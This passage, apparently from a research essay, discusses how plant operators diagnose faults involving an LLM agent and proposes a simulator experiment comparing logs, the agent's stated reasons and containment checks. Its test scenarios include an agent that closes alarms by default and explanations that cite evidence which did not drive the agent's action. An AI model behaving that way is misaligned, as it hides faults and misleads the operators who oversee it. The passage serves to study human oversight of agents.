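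Explanations may help less in an alarm flood because they take time to read. If ten alarms arrived in ten minutes and the operator had to check one agent trace for each, the checks would take nearly 17 minutes with ordinary logs and just over seven with diagrams, at the speeds Yan and colleagues measured. At the speed of Joshi's technical participants, they would take 30 minutes even with the structured reports. These reading speeds come from coding tasks, and the alarm rate is hypothetical because none of these studies measured alarm rates in a live plant.

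During a flood, the operator needs a short account that starts with the most likely fault. Vyas and Mercangöz designed their agent to produce something close to this. It chooses faults from a fixed catalogue, ranks them, gives the evidence for and against each, and suggests checks to tell them apart. For the pump, the first line might be "Sensor frozen: no change for hours; measure vibration by hand." The agent cannot name a fault that is missing from the catalogue. It was tested on a simulated plant without operators, so the tests do not show whether the list helps people.

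An investigator with several days can use the full trace. A particle accelerator operator interviewed for *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) estimated that operators diagnose and solve 75% to 80% of problems almost immediately. The rest take longer, and operators occasionally hand one to a machine expert. This is one person's estimate from an unusual facility, but it suggests that a short list and a full trace would both get used, often by different people.

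### An experiment that would settle the question

There appears to be no controlled study of how quickly operators or maintenance staff find an LLM agent's faults in a live plant. Nor does any study described here compare the same plant logs with and without the agent's reasons. A good simulator would be enough for a first test. Teams of one operator and one maintenance engineer would face the same injected faults, with chance deciding which of three versions each team got:

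| Version | What the team gets |
|---|---|
| Logs only | The linked trace, the data historian and the equipment register |
| Logs with reasons | The same, plus the agent's stated reason for each action |
| Containment | The same as logs only, plus checks that can stop an action and show which rule it broke |

Every team needs access to the historian and the register, because even a skilled team couldn't detect the frozen sensor without them. The faults should include a frozen sensor, a wrong manual, both together, and an agent that closes alarms by default. At least one fault should be outside what the checks cover, such as a replacement pump that nobody entered in the register. Otherwise, the containment teams could identify every fault just by seeing which check failed. Some runs should contain no fault, to catch teams that blame the agent every time.

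Some of the reasons should also be false. The chocolate-inspection experiment in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) used a simulated AI and hand-placed highlights. In a tenth of the trials, the AI correctly reported a fault but the highlight marked the wrong place. In the plant version, some reasons would similarly cite evidence that had not affected the agent's action.

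The main score would be the time from the first alarm to a correct diagnosis, which must name every injected fault. The analysis should include teams that never find the answer, recorded as unsolved at the time limit. Dropping them would make a version that helped only with easy faults look fast. Injecting the faults also gives researchers established right answers to score diagnoses against, which *DiLLS* (2026), a study of people diagnosing groups of agents, did not have.

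Trust, agreement and damage to the plant each need a separate score. Damage needs its own because the containment teams might save the pump without learning what was wrong, and a team with logs might find both faults after the trip. Each version should also run under two time limits, 40 minutes with other alarms arriving and several days with no plant to run.

The experiment would have to be larger than the debugging studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct diagnoses from 60% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

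n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.2² ≈ 79

independent diagnoses for each time limit. Several diagnoses by the same team are not fully independent, so the real number would be higher. Plants that already train operators on a simulator could share the work by adding the same faults to their ordinary training sessions.
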